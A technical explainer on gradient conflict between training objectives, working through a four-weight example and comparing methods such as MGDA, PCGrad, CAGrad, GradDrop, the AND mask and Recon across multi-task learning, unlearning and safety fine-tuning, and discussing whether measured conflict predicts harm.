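# Gradient conflict between training objectives as a guide to safe selective updates

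## What does it mean for two training objectives to conflict?

Gradient conflict occurs when a small step from a neural network's current settings improves it on one training objective but makes it worse on another. Engineers can detect this before taking the step by comparing the two objectives' gradients, and many training methods use the comparison to decide what to change in a model and what to leave alone.

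Four fields of machine learning use the idea of conflicting objectives. In multi-task learning, a single model is trained on several tasks at once, and improving its performance on one can worsen its performance on another. In continual learning, a model is trained on one task after another, and the goal is to keep its earlier abilities intact. In unlearning, the goal is to remove the influence of some training data (the forget set) without changing the model's behaviour on other data (the retain set). In safety fine-tuning, the goal is to keep a model refusing harmful requests while further training, often on a customer's data, teaches it something else.

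Two roles recur in all four fields. The target objective is the loss that the current training step should reduce, and the protected objective is the loss that the step must not increase. In multi-task learning, every task has both roles at once, but in the other three fields the roles are usually fixed in advance.

### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a single number, computed on some data, that is low when the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

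The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, with the other weights fixed. If the entry is 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and if it is -1, the same change lowers the loss by about 0.01. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, computes a new gradient at the new weights, and repeats. This multiple is called the learning rate. In practice, training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data, so the estimate varies from batch to batch.

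### Deriving the test

Let A be the target loss and B the protected loss, with gradients a and b at the current weights w. If the weights change by a small amount d, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates B by a straight slope:

B(w + d) ≈ B(w) + b · d

The term b · d is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A gradient descent step on the target loss alone, with learning rate η, is d = -ηa. Substituting this gives

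B(w - ηa) ≈ B(w) - η(a · b)

Because the learning rate is positive, the step on A also lowers B when a · b is positive. Gradient conflict means that a · b is negative, so the step raises B. The expansion leaves out curvature, the way the gradient changes as the weights move, and the resulting error shrinks faster than the step does.

Suppose a model has four weights, the target gradient is (2, 1, -1, 3), and the protected gradient is (1, -1, -1, -1). Their dot product is 2 - 1 + 1 - 3 = -1, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. With a learning rate of 0.01, a plain step on the target lowers the target loss by about 0.15 (the target gradient's dot product with itself is 15) and raises the protected loss by about 0.01.

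Researchers often report the cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It runs from -1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (exactly aligned), and here it is -1/(√15 × √4), or about -0.13. The cosine has the same sign as the dot product but doesn't reflect the gradients' sizes, which can matter a good deal. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) describes a controller that learns to balance and navigate. At low pitch (little forward or backward tilt), the average balance gradient was 36.4 times as long as the average navigation gradient, but at medium and high pitch the two were nearly equal.

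Whether two losses conflict depends on the current weights and the batch of data, and a conflict can disappear at the next step, so it is risky to call two tasks conflicting without qualification. In the same experiment, balance and navigation agreed weakly on average, with a mean cosine of 0.211 over all updates, yet 30.4% of the individual updates had a negative cosine. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained shopping agents on two signals, a reward for completing the task and guidance from a better-informed teacher, and 48.2% of the gradient pairs in one training log conflicted.

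### The sign convention, and why unlearning papers reverse it

The test assumes that training should lower both losses, but unlearning often aims to raise one of them. A common approach, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set by adding a multiple of the forget gradient to the weights, where ordinary training would subtract it. A positive dot product between the forget and retain gradients then indicates conflict, because the same step also raises the retain loss.

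Much of the unlearning literature uses this reversed form. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the two gradients and found it positive in every setting tested. The cosine was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, and high when it had to forget a random tenth of its data, as expected, since a random tenth resembles the rest. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the dot product itself to measure how hard an unlearning problem is. It proves that, for gradients of fixed length, the smallest first-order increase in the retain loss needed to achieve a given rise in the forget loss never falls as the dot product grows.

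Putting the minus sign inside the loss removes the confusion. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) writes gradient ascent as minimising the negative of the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. Other papers define their unlearning loss as something to minimise from the start. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, so they allow an update only where the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) likewise encourages alignment between the two gradients.

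In the four-weight example, suppose that (2, 1, -1, 3) is the gradient of a negated forget loss. The gradient of the forget loss itself is then (-2, -1, 1, -3), and its dot product with the protected gradient is +1 instead of -1, although the conflict is the same. When every objective is written as a loss to minimise, a negative dot product means conflict in all four fields.

### Pareto stationarity

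*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for fine-tuning language models without loss of safety, defines conflict as a negative cosine between the gradients. It adds that a step which improves one objective will then necessarily harm the other, but this is true only when the cosine is exactly -1. In the example, adding the two gradients gives (3, 0, -2, 2), and a step against that sum lowers both losses, the target loss at a rate of 14 per unit of learning rate and the protected loss at a rate of 3.

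Weights at which no direction lowers all the losses at first order are Pareto stationary. An equivalent definition is that some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to one, equals zero. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, give an example with a single weight θ and the losses ½θ² and ½(θ - 1)². One loss is lowest at 0 and the other at 1. At θ = ½ the gradients are ½ and -½, which cancel, and moving the weight either way helps one loss at the expense of the other. (The same is true everywhere between 0 and 1.)

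When there are two losses and neither gradient is zero, this cancellation happens only if the cosine between the gradients is -1. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) gives a test for the general case, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If its length is zero, the model's weights are Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction improves every task. In the four-weight example, the shortest average mixes the target and protected gradients in the proportion 5 to 16, and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate, about 2.8.

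Pareto stationarity is weaker than Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no other weights would improve one loss without worsening another. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) states that every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but that the converse needs extra assumptions, such as strictly convex losses. Neural networks generally don't meet these assumptions, so a model can reach a point where no small step improves every loss to first order, even though much better weights exist some distance away.

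The conflicts that Yi and colleagues measured are much less extreme. The cosine between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data and the gradient of a set of safety examples was 0.02 when none of the user's data was harmful, -0.13 when three quarters of it was, and -0.16 when all of it was. At such angles, protection seems to reduce target progress very little. Cai and colleagues show that, for a step of fixed length, preventing any first-order change in the retain loss multiplies the maximum achievable forgetting by the sine of the angle between the gradients. The same holds for any target and protected loss in conflict. At a cosine of -0.13 the sine is about 0.99, so protection reduces target progress by less than 1%, whereas at -0.9 it would reduce it by more than half.

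### Five steps from the same two gradients

The table shows five rules for responding to a conflict, each applied to the four-weight example. "Progress" is the first-order decrease in a loss per unit of learning rate, so a negative number means the loss rises.

| Rule | Direction subtracted from the weights | Length | Target progress | Protected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain target step | (2, 1, -1, 3) | 3.87 | 15 | -1 |
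| Sum of both gradients | (3, 0, -2, 2) | 4.12 | 14 | 3 |
| Projection | (2.25, 0.75, -1.25, 2.75) | 3.84 | 14.75 | 0 |
| Sign mask | (2, 0, -1, 0) | 2.24 | 5 | 3 |
| Last two weights frozen | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 5 | 1 |

These rules are answers to three separate decisions, which are easy to run together.

The sum and the projection both keep every weight available and change the direction of the update. The sum is ordinary training on both losses at once. It works here, but it isn't guaranteed to. If the target gradient were ten times as long, the cosine would still be -0.13, but the sum's progress on the protected loss would be -10 + 4 = -6, because the longer gradient would outweigh the shorter one.

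Projection removes the part of the target gradient that opposes the protected gradient. It divides the dot product of the two gradients by the squared length of the protected gradient, then subtracts that multiple of the protected gradient from the target gradient. In the example the multiple is -1/4, so this means adding a quarter of the protected gradient. The result has a dot product of exactly zero with the protected gradient, however long the target gradient is, and this is the smallest change to the target gradient that removes the conflict. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply projection to each task's gradient in turn, a method they call PCGrad. *CORD* and SafeGrad project only the target gradient and then add the protected gradient, so that training continues on both losses. With equal weight on the two, this gives target progress of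 13.75 and protected progress of 4 in the example, the same protected progress as the protected gradient would make alone.

A sign mask changes each weight only if both gradients push it in the same direction. Here it changes the first and third weights and leaves the second and fourth as they are. The product of two entries with the same sign is never negative, so a masked step never increases the protected loss at first order. But the condition is stricter than it needs to be. The fourth weight accounts for 9 of the 15 units of target progress, and the mask discards all of it, while projection only reduces it.

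The five steps in the table differ in length, and the mask makes less progress on the target partly because its step is short. Stretching the masked step to the length of the sum raises its target progress from 5 to about 9.2 and its protected progress from 3 to about 5.5, compared with 14 and 3 for the sum. The two tied on the protected loss only because the masked step is shorter. At equal length, the mask makes nearly twice as much progress as the sum on the protected loss and about a third less on the target.

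Some methods include such a correction. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) describes a mask that compares an optimiser's proposed step with the current gradient and multiplies the entries it keeps by the number of weights divided by one more than the number of entries kept. If it kept two entries out of four, the factor would be 4/3. Comparisons between published methods can mislead if one rescales its steps and the other doesn't.

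**Which modules to freeze.** A module is a block of weights with a common function, such as one weight matrix in one layer. Suppose the first two weights form one module and the last two another. The dot product is 2 - 1 = 1 within the first module and 1 - 3 = -2 within the second. The net conflict is all in the second module, so freezing it leaves a step that lowers both losses. Freezing the first module instead would leave the step (0, 0, -1, 3), which raises the protected loss twice as fast as the plain step does. Freezing whole modules is also coarse, because freezing the second module blocks updates to the third weight, where the gradients agree, and still allows updates to the second weight, where they conflict.

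In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weight matrices and train an addition to each one, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an addition of rank 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The addition can still alter every entry of the matrix that the model effectively uses, so LoRA limits which combinations of changes are possible but doesn't shield any particular weight.

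Sondej and colleagues combine these choices. They apply a sign mask, and they confine unlearning to the first layer of each MLP, the feed-forward block of a language model, because changing some other modules badly damaged general performance and contributed little to forgetting.

### What "safe" means here

In this literature, a selective update is safe if, to first order, it does not increase a loss measured on chosen reference data. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) states two assumptions behind its version of this test: the step is small enough for the loss to change approximately linearly, and the stored examples are representative of the earlier tasks. The test also requires the weights to move in the direction the method computed. Yu and colleagues point out in *CORD* that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, can change the direction of the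 step through its momentum and its separate scaling of each weight.

What a conflict means depends mostly on the reference data. Yi and colleagues use 100 safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with the responses that the model should give. To first order, an update that is safe with respect to those examples does not raise the average loss on them, though it may raise the loss on a few. When Sondej and colleagues train a model to unlearn Python coding, they use Wikipedia text as the retain set. An update that passes a check against that text preserves the model's ability to predict encyclopedia articles, but it could weaken the model's refusals undetected.

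## How does multi-task learning act on conflicting gradients?

In multi-task learning, every task is both a target and a protected objective, so when two gradients conflict, a method has to trade progress on one task against progress on the other. Joint training, the usual baseline, adds the gradients with fixed weights. Most alternatives choose new weights at every step. Others compare the signs of the gradients entry by entry, and one method, Recon, gives the tasks separate copies of the layers where their gradients conflict most.

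### MGDA

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to neural networks, steps against the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, the same one that tests for Pareto stationarity. For two tasks with gradients a and b, the weight on a is

α = (b - a) · b / ‖a - b‖²

where ‖ ‖ means length, and b gets the rest. (A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.) In the four-weight example, with target gradient (2, 1, -1, 3) and protected gradient (1, -1, -1, -1), α is 5/21, which is the 5-to-16 mix given earlier. For more than two tasks, Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which starts from equal weights and repeatedly moves weight towards the task that currently improves most slowly.

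All tasks with a positive weight in the shortest average improve at the same first-order rate, and the rest improve at least as fast, but progress can be slower than with the plain sum. If the target gradient in the example were ten times as long, MGDA would cut its weight to below 1%, and both losses would fall at a rate of about 3.9 per unit of learning rate. The plain sum would lower the target loss at a rate of 1,490 but raise the protected loss.

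This caution can sharply reduce accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, trained an image classifier on 500 labelled images, with two auxiliary losses on unlabelled ones. Accuracy was 67.1% with an ordinary weighted sum and 49.3% with MGDA, because MGDA did too little to optimize the main task.

MGDA did much better in Sener and Koltun's own experiments. They used CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and treated each attribute as a task. MGDA's average error was 8.25%, compared with 9.62% for joint training and 8.77% for separate networks. MGDA normally needs one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) through the shared layers per task. Sener and Koltun instead compared gradients at the output of the shared layers. This needs only one pass through those layers, and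 it cut training time on CelebA from 430 hours to 16.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues, who introduced PCGrad, argue that conflict does little harm by itself, since the average gradient still points downhill on the average loss. In their account the harm comes when three conditions coincide:

- the gradients conflict;
- one gradient is much longer than the other, so it dominates the sum;
- the loss has high positive curvature along the step.

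Curvature makes the first-order estimate too optimistic. The dominant task gains less than estimated, and the other task loses more.

PCGrad removes the first condition. For each task i, it goes through the other tasks in random order, and wherever g_i has a negative dot product with g_j, it makes the replacement

g_i ← g_i - (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

Here g_j is always task j's original gradient, while g_i keeps any changes from earlier projections. PCGrad then adds the modified gradients. In the four-weight example, the target gradient becomes (2.25, 0.75, -1.25, 2.75), as before, and the protected gradient becomes about (1.13, -0.93, -1.07, -0.80). Their sum makes progress of 14.75 on the target loss and 3.93 on the protected loss, compared with 14 and 3 for the sum of the original gradients.

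With two tasks, a PCGrad step never raises either loss at first order, but with three or more tasks it can raise a task's loss. For example, PCGrad might project g_1 against g_2 and then project the result against g_3. If g_2 and g_3 conflict, the second projection pushes g_1 back into conflict with g_2, so the final step depends on the order of the projections.

Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a small enough learning rate, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the cosine between the gradients is exactly -1. The second outcome can be poor, as it is for the earlier one-weight losses ½θ² and ½(θ - 1)². Their gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so projection reduces both to zero and PCGrad stops. If it starts at 0.9, it never moves, although the summed loss is 0.41 there and 0.25 at 0.5. Yu and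 colleagues answer that the noise in batch gradients makes a cosine of exactly -1 unlikely in practice, which seems right for a network with millions of weights.

A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step would. One condition is that the cosine between the two gradients is at or below minus their similarity in length, 2‖a‖‖b‖ / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²), which is 1 for gradients of equal length and close to 0 for very unequal ones. In the example the similarity is 0.82, so a cosine of -0.13 is far too high. If the target gradient were ten times as long, the similarity would fall to 0.10 and the same cosine would meet this condition.

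The theorem also requires high curvature and a learning rate at least double the maximum that the convergence theorem allows, so no learning rate satisfies both theorems. At such a rate, the ordinary step doesn't lower the summed loss, so it is a weak baseline.

The evidence for PCGrad is therefore mostly experimental. Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into 20 classification tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. Adding PCGrad to a routing network, a stronger architecture, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

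The largest gains came on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while ordinary training of a shared controller failed to learn half of the tasks in either. Liu and colleagues later ran the same benchmarks ten times per method and found a smaller but still large advantage. PCGrad's success rate was 72% on the smaller benchmark and 50% on the larger one, compared with 49% and 36% for ordinary training.

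When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects both, but a method can instead project only one. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) uses this choice to prioritise tasks. Its method picks a task at random, with a higher probability for tasks that have a higher loss, leaves that task's gradient unchanged, and projects any gradient that conflicts with it. On a model that interprets driving scenes, this and similar priority schemes improved the object-detection score by up to 4.6% over PCGrad. Bohn and colleagues decided against always leaving the top-priority task's gradient unchanged, because in many cases this would favour that task too much.

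### CAGrad

Liu and colleagues raise two objections to PCGrad. First, it does not optimise a clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. Second, its success in practice depends on projecting in random order, which suggests to them that the intuition of removing the conflicting part of a gradient "might not be always correct".

The objection about order doesn't apply to two tasks, because their order makes no difference. The objection about convergence is harder to answer. Yu and colleagues extend their theorem to more than two convex losses, but only by assuming that the modified step stays within 60 degrees of the unmodified one. MGDA and PCGrad can also stop at any Pareto stationary point they reach, including one with a needlessly high average loss.

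Liu and colleagues' alternative, CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), starts from an explicit objective. Let g_0 be the average gradient. At each step CAGrad looks for the direction d that solves

maximise over d: the smallest of the dot products g_i · d, subject to ‖d - g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖

CAGrad searches a ball around the average gradient for the step that most helps the worst-off task. The constant c sets the radius of the ball. At c = 0 the only candidate is the average gradient, and as c grows without limit, the step's direction approaches MGDA's. For any c below 1, every step has a positive dot product with the average gradient, so CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss and can't stop early at an arbitrary compromise.

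The problem has an equivalent form with only one unknown per task, which avoids an impractical direct search over millions of model weights. The solution is the average gradient plus a multiple of a weighted average of the task gradients.

As Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Recon*, joint training, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad therefore differ only in how they weight the tasks. The table shows this for the four-weight example. Progress is the first-order decrease in each loss, with every step scaled to length 1 so that methods with longer steps gain no advantage.

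| Rule | Weight on target | Weight on protected | Target progress | Protected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | 50% | 3.40 | 0.73 |
| PCGrad | 46% | 54% | 3.25 | 0.87 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 2.48 | 1.36 |
| MGDA | 24% | 76% | 1.68 | 1.68 |

PCGrad stays close to the plain average here because the conflict is mild. For the same reason, a fixed set of well-tuned weights is a strong alternative to all three rules.

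In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CAGrad outperformed PCGrad on two datasets, but a loss-weighting method outperformed CAGrad on one of them. They measured the average drop in performance relative to training a separate network for each task. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, the drop was 0.2% for CAGrad, 1.4% for MGDA, 4.0% for PCGrad and 5.6% for joint training with equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with two tasks, it was 11.6% for CAGrad and 18.3% for PCGrad, but only 9.5% for joint training with loss weights based on estimated uncertainty.

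On Meta-World, CAGrad had a success rate of 83% on the 10-task benchmark and 52% on the 50-task benchmark. Computing 50 gradients per step is slow, so Liu and colleagues also tried a version that computes separate gradients for only 8 randomly chosen tasks. This version matched PCGrad's 50% success rate and took 11.4 seconds per step, compared with 59.8 for PCGrad.

### GradDrop and the AND mask

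Reweighting treats each gradient as a whole. The sign-based rules look inside it, and can therefore treat one entry differently from the next.

GradDrop (gradient sign dropout), which Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, introduced, picks a winning sign at each position and discards the gradients with the other sign. It usually works on gradients at the output of the last shared layer, which is cheaper than working on every weight. The probability that the positive sign wins is

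P = ½ (1 + Σg_i / Σ|g_i|)

If two tasks have gradient entries of 7 and -3, P is ½(1 + 4/10) = 0.7. GradDrop keeps the 7 with probability 0.7 and the -3 with probability 0.3. The expected value is 4.9 - 0.9 = 4, the same as the plain sum. GradDrop therefore adds noise where the tasks disagree without changing the average gradient.

Chen and colleagues prove that GradDrop stops only where every task's gradient is zero. In the one-weight example, it would never settle at θ = ½, because it would keep following one loss or the other. They consider this an advantage because it moves training away from poor compromises and towards weights that suit every task. However, no individual step is safe for the task whose gradient is dropped, whereas a sign mask that requires agreement would leave a weight unchanged when the tasks' gradients have opposite signs.

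On CelebA, with a small nine-layer network, GradDrop had an error of 8.52%, against 8.71% for joint training. But a control that chose the sign by a coin flip, regardless of the gradients, reached 8.60%, so more than half of the gain required no measurement of conflict. The measurement mattered more when Chen and colleagues trained a model to detect vehicles in 3D scans. On a score that also accounts for each vehicle's heading, joint training got 69.9%, the coin flip 66.6% and GradDrop 72.4%.

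Four of these papers report error rates on CelebA, and the results disagree. The table gives the average error in percent. The networks and settings vary, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiments by | Joint training | MGDA | PCGrad | GradDrop | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | | | |
| Yu and colleagues | | 8.95 | 8.69 | | |
| Chen and colleagues | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.72 | 8.52 | |
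| Shi and colleagues | 8.33 | | 8.64 | 8.33 | 8.31 |

MGDA does much better or much worse than joint training, depending on who ran it. PCGrad doesn't beat joint training in either of the two rows that include both. Each new method does better in the paper that introduced it than in later ones, which is a reason to discount the original numbers somewhat.

The AND mask has a different origin. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, wanted a network to learn patterns that hold in every environment its data come from, and to ignore shortcuts that work in only some of them. Their mask keeps an entry of the average gradient only if enough environments agree on its sign:

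|Σ sign(g_e)| ≥ τd

Here g_e is the entry for environment e, d is the number of environments, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine entries must have the same sign. With two losses, any threshold above zero requires both signs to match. Sondej and colleagues later used this two-loss mask for unlearning. Parascandolo and colleagues considered cosine similarity and rejected it, partly because a single number for the whole gradient doesn't give precise information about different patterns within the network.

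They tested the mask on artificial data where each example had two clues to its class: an intricate spiral pattern shared by all environments, and a simple shortcut that changed between environments. On test data with random shortcuts, the AND mask was the only method to reach perfect accuracy. At the highest thresholds, most of the gradient entries that survived the mask carried signal from the spirals. When they reversed the mask to keep only entries with conflicting signs, that signal dropped sharply. Agreement in sign therefore identified the shared pattern, though the dataset was designed to separate that pattern clearly from the shortcut.

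A second test used real images with random labels, so there was no shared pattern to learn. Ordinary training memorised the labels anyway, but raising the threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned and generalised.

Parascandolo and colleagues doubt that the mask is practical for every application. One difficulty is that training can get stuck when too few entries pass. *SAND-mask* (2021), a follow-up, also checks whether the gradients agree in size, and gives each entry a graded weight instead of simply keeping or dropping it. The paper presents this as a way to lower the threshold, and so avoid getting stuck, while still favouring patterns common to all environments.

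### Recon

All of these rules respond to a conflict once it has appeared, and Shi and colleagues found that they hardly make later conflicts rarer. They trained a network to classify two overlaid images, one of a handwritten digit and one of an item of clothing, and recorded the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at every step. With joint training, about 12.6% of the cosines were below -0.01. PCGrad reduced that share by about 4% in relative terms, MGDA by 8%, and CAGrad not at all. A rule can still handle each conflict well without preventing the next, but these results suggest that the conflicts come from the tasks and the way they share weights.

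Recon therefore changes which weights the tasks share. It works as follows:

1. Train the shared network for a while. Shi and colleagues use the first quarter of a normal training run.
2. At each step, count for every layer the pairs of tasks whose gradients in that layer have a cosine below a threshold S. Add up the counts over all steps.
3. Take the K layers with the highest totals and give each task its own copy of them.
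4. Train the modified network from scratch.

Recon is an early example of using gradient conflict to choose where to change a network. On the overlaid images, it split only 1.4% of the shared weights and cut the share of cosines below -0.01 by 70%. On Cityscapes it split 12.8%, and the relative error in estimating depth fell from 116 to 43, compared with 30 for a separate network. Accuracy on the other task, labelling the parts of the scene, stayed the same. Recon also improved the overall results of MGDA, PCGrad, GradDrop and CAGrad on every dataset where Shi and colleagues combined it with them.

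With the threshold at S = 0, the score counts many slight conflicts, and performance drops. Shi and colleagues think some of these conflicts help the network learn common structure. At S = -0.15, the score misses too many serious conflicts.

Extra weights alone might explain the improvement, so Shi and colleagues also split layers at random. In each of three runs with CAGrad, random splitting gave worse results than Recon, even though it produced much larger networks. This comparison is weak, however, because accuracy on the clothing task also fell below that of the unmodified network in all three runs, once from 89% to 64%. Random splitting evidently does harm of its own, so it is easier to beat than a sensible choice of layers made without gradients.

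The theory also gives no particular reason to split the layers in conflict rather than others. Shi and colleagues prove that one gradient step taken after splitting layers reaches a lower total loss than one taken before splitting, provided that cos φ · ‖g_i‖ < ‖g_j‖ for every pair of tasks in the chosen layers. But any two different gradients of equal length meet this condition, even if they point in nearly the same direction, so the theorem supports splitting layers in general.

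For a given architecture, Recon found much the same layers at different stages of training, with different training methods and even on different datasets, so the results of one search can be reused. This also suggests that the scores depend more on the architecture than on the tasks, which would seriously limit their use for finding where a network stores a particular behaviour.

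## Does measured conflict predict harm?

Methods such as PCGrad are based on two claims about gradient conflict. The first is that if two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, training on both tasks will produce a worse model. The second is that removing the conflict will produce a better one. Either claim could be true without the other. Conflict might reliably predict harm, but removing it might not help because the tasks need different features. Or a method that removes conflict might improve models for an unrelated reason, such as the noise it adds to training.

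The first-order test doesn't establish either claim, because it covers only the next small step and the data that produced the gradients. The performance that matters is measured after many thousands of steps, on data the model never saw in training.

### Conflict and accuracy on new data

Researchers call it negative transfer when extra tasks make a model worse at the task they care about. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, tested whether conflict predicts it over a single training step. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The main task was to classify either paintings or quick doodles, and a mixture of four other styles served as the auxiliary task. They first trained a network on the main task alone for 25,000 steps. Starting from those same weights each time, they then repeated this procedure with many different batches:

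1. Measure the cosine between the main gradient and the auxiliary gradient.
2. Take one step on the main gradient plus λ times the auxiliary gradient, for several values of λ from 1/16 to 1.
3. Subtract the validation performance that a step on the main gradient alone would have given.

The transfer gain is negative when the auxiliary task does harm. It did not correlate strongly with the cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients were closely aligned.

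Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Weight decay can conflict with the main loss and still improve accuracy on new data, because it limits overfitting. They suggest that a conflicting auxiliary task can help in the same way, even though it raises the training loss.

In full training runs, transfer depended more on how well the mixed training data matched the test data. On test paintings, a small amount of auxiliary data increased the network's confidence and accuracy, while a large amount reversed both effects. On doodles, any amount of auxiliary data hurt performance.

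The one-step test is limited because a single step changes accuracy very little. Most of the cosines were also close to zero, so there were few strong conflicts to learn from.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, studied whole training runs instead. They took three of the 20 classification tasks in CIFAR-100 and trained each one alongside randomly chosen partners, in groups of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the main task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients. When this cosine was low, optimisation went worse in several ways, such as the network ending up at sharper points, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more. But the cosine had very little correlation with test accuracy. On the task of telling fish apart, the group with the lowest cosine had the highest accuracy.

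This measure depends partly on the number of tasks, because the sum includes the main task's own gradient. If all the gradients had equal length and were perpendicular, the cosine would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty, even though no pair conflicts. Larger groups also bring more training images, which could raise accuracy. So the experiment is weaker evidence about conflict between pairs of tasks than it first appears.

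Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues helps explain why the training loss is a poor guide. They split Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, into two halves and trained a network on both. Adding the second half improved test accuracy on the first half's task, whereas shuffling the second half's labels reduced it. Both effects were visible early, when the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value. They appeared even between networks with the same training loss, so a test that predicts changes in the training loss can't detect them.

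Conflict is also common within a single task. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image with the gradients of one task on two different images. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the cosines between tasks all fell within the range of the cosines between images. On CelebA's face photographs, the cosines between images mostly fell within the range of the cosines between tasks. The difference was clearer in gradient length, which was less similar between tasks than between images in every setting.

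This comparison weakens the case for treating a negative cosine as a sign of harm, although Elich and colleagues call it coarse. Examples conflict constantly during training on a single task, yet researchers still train one network on all the images.

Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) ran an early test on language models in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*. They fine-tuned two versions of T5, a model far smaller than today's, on two collections of language tasks. One version had a separate output module for each task, and the other shared every weight. Conflict in the shared encoder followed a similar course in both versions, and so did transfer between tasks. Joint training lowered accuracy by about two points in both versions on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. It raised accuracy on RTE, a much smaller dataset of the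 same kind, by four points in one version and nine in the other.

In these experiments, conflict rarely predicted negative transfer. When Mueller and colleagues left out the prompts that tell T5 which task to do, the gradients conflicted slightly less towards the end of training, but the average score on one collection was about 70, compared to 76 when prompts were included. The model scored lower because it had to guess the task, but the result still shows that performance can be worse when gradients conflict less.

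### How batch noise hides conflict

Weak correlations could also come from poor measurement, because a gradient measured on one batch is the true gradient plus noise. If the two gradients come from independent batches, the noise doesn't change their dot product on average, but it makes both of them longer. The measured cosine is therefore too close to zero:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √((1 + r_a)(1 + r_b))

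Here r_a is the squared length of the noise in loss a's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient, and r_b is the same ratio for loss b.

Suppose that two true gradients each have a squared length of 1, that their cosine is -0.5, and that the noise in each has a squared length of 99. Each measured gradient then has a squared length of about 100, and the measured cosine is about -0.5/100 = -0.005. The strong conflict now looks like no relationship, and Recon's threshold of -0.15 would miss it. Likewise, the small negative cosines that Yi and colleagues measured between user data and safety examples may understate the true conflict, so protection could reduce target progress more than those values imply.

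Noise also makes projection less effective. Projection with the true gradients would add half of the protected gradient to the target gradient and remove the conflict completely, but with the measured gradients it adds only 0.005 times the protected gradient. The target gradient's expected dot product with the true protected gradient changes from -0.5 to about -0.495, so projection removes only 1% of the real conflict, even though the two measured gradients end up perpendicular.

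The measured cosine is more likely to have the right sign when the noise is spread over more directions. If the noise is spread evenly over D directions, the measured cosine varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. With a million directions, the standard deviation is 0.001, and a cosine of -0.005 would almost always be measured as negative. With a thousand directions, it is about 0.03, and the measured cosine would be negative only about 56% of the time. The noise in real networks is uneven, so the effective number of directions can be much smaller than the number of weights. The sign of a single weight's gradient can be even less reliable.

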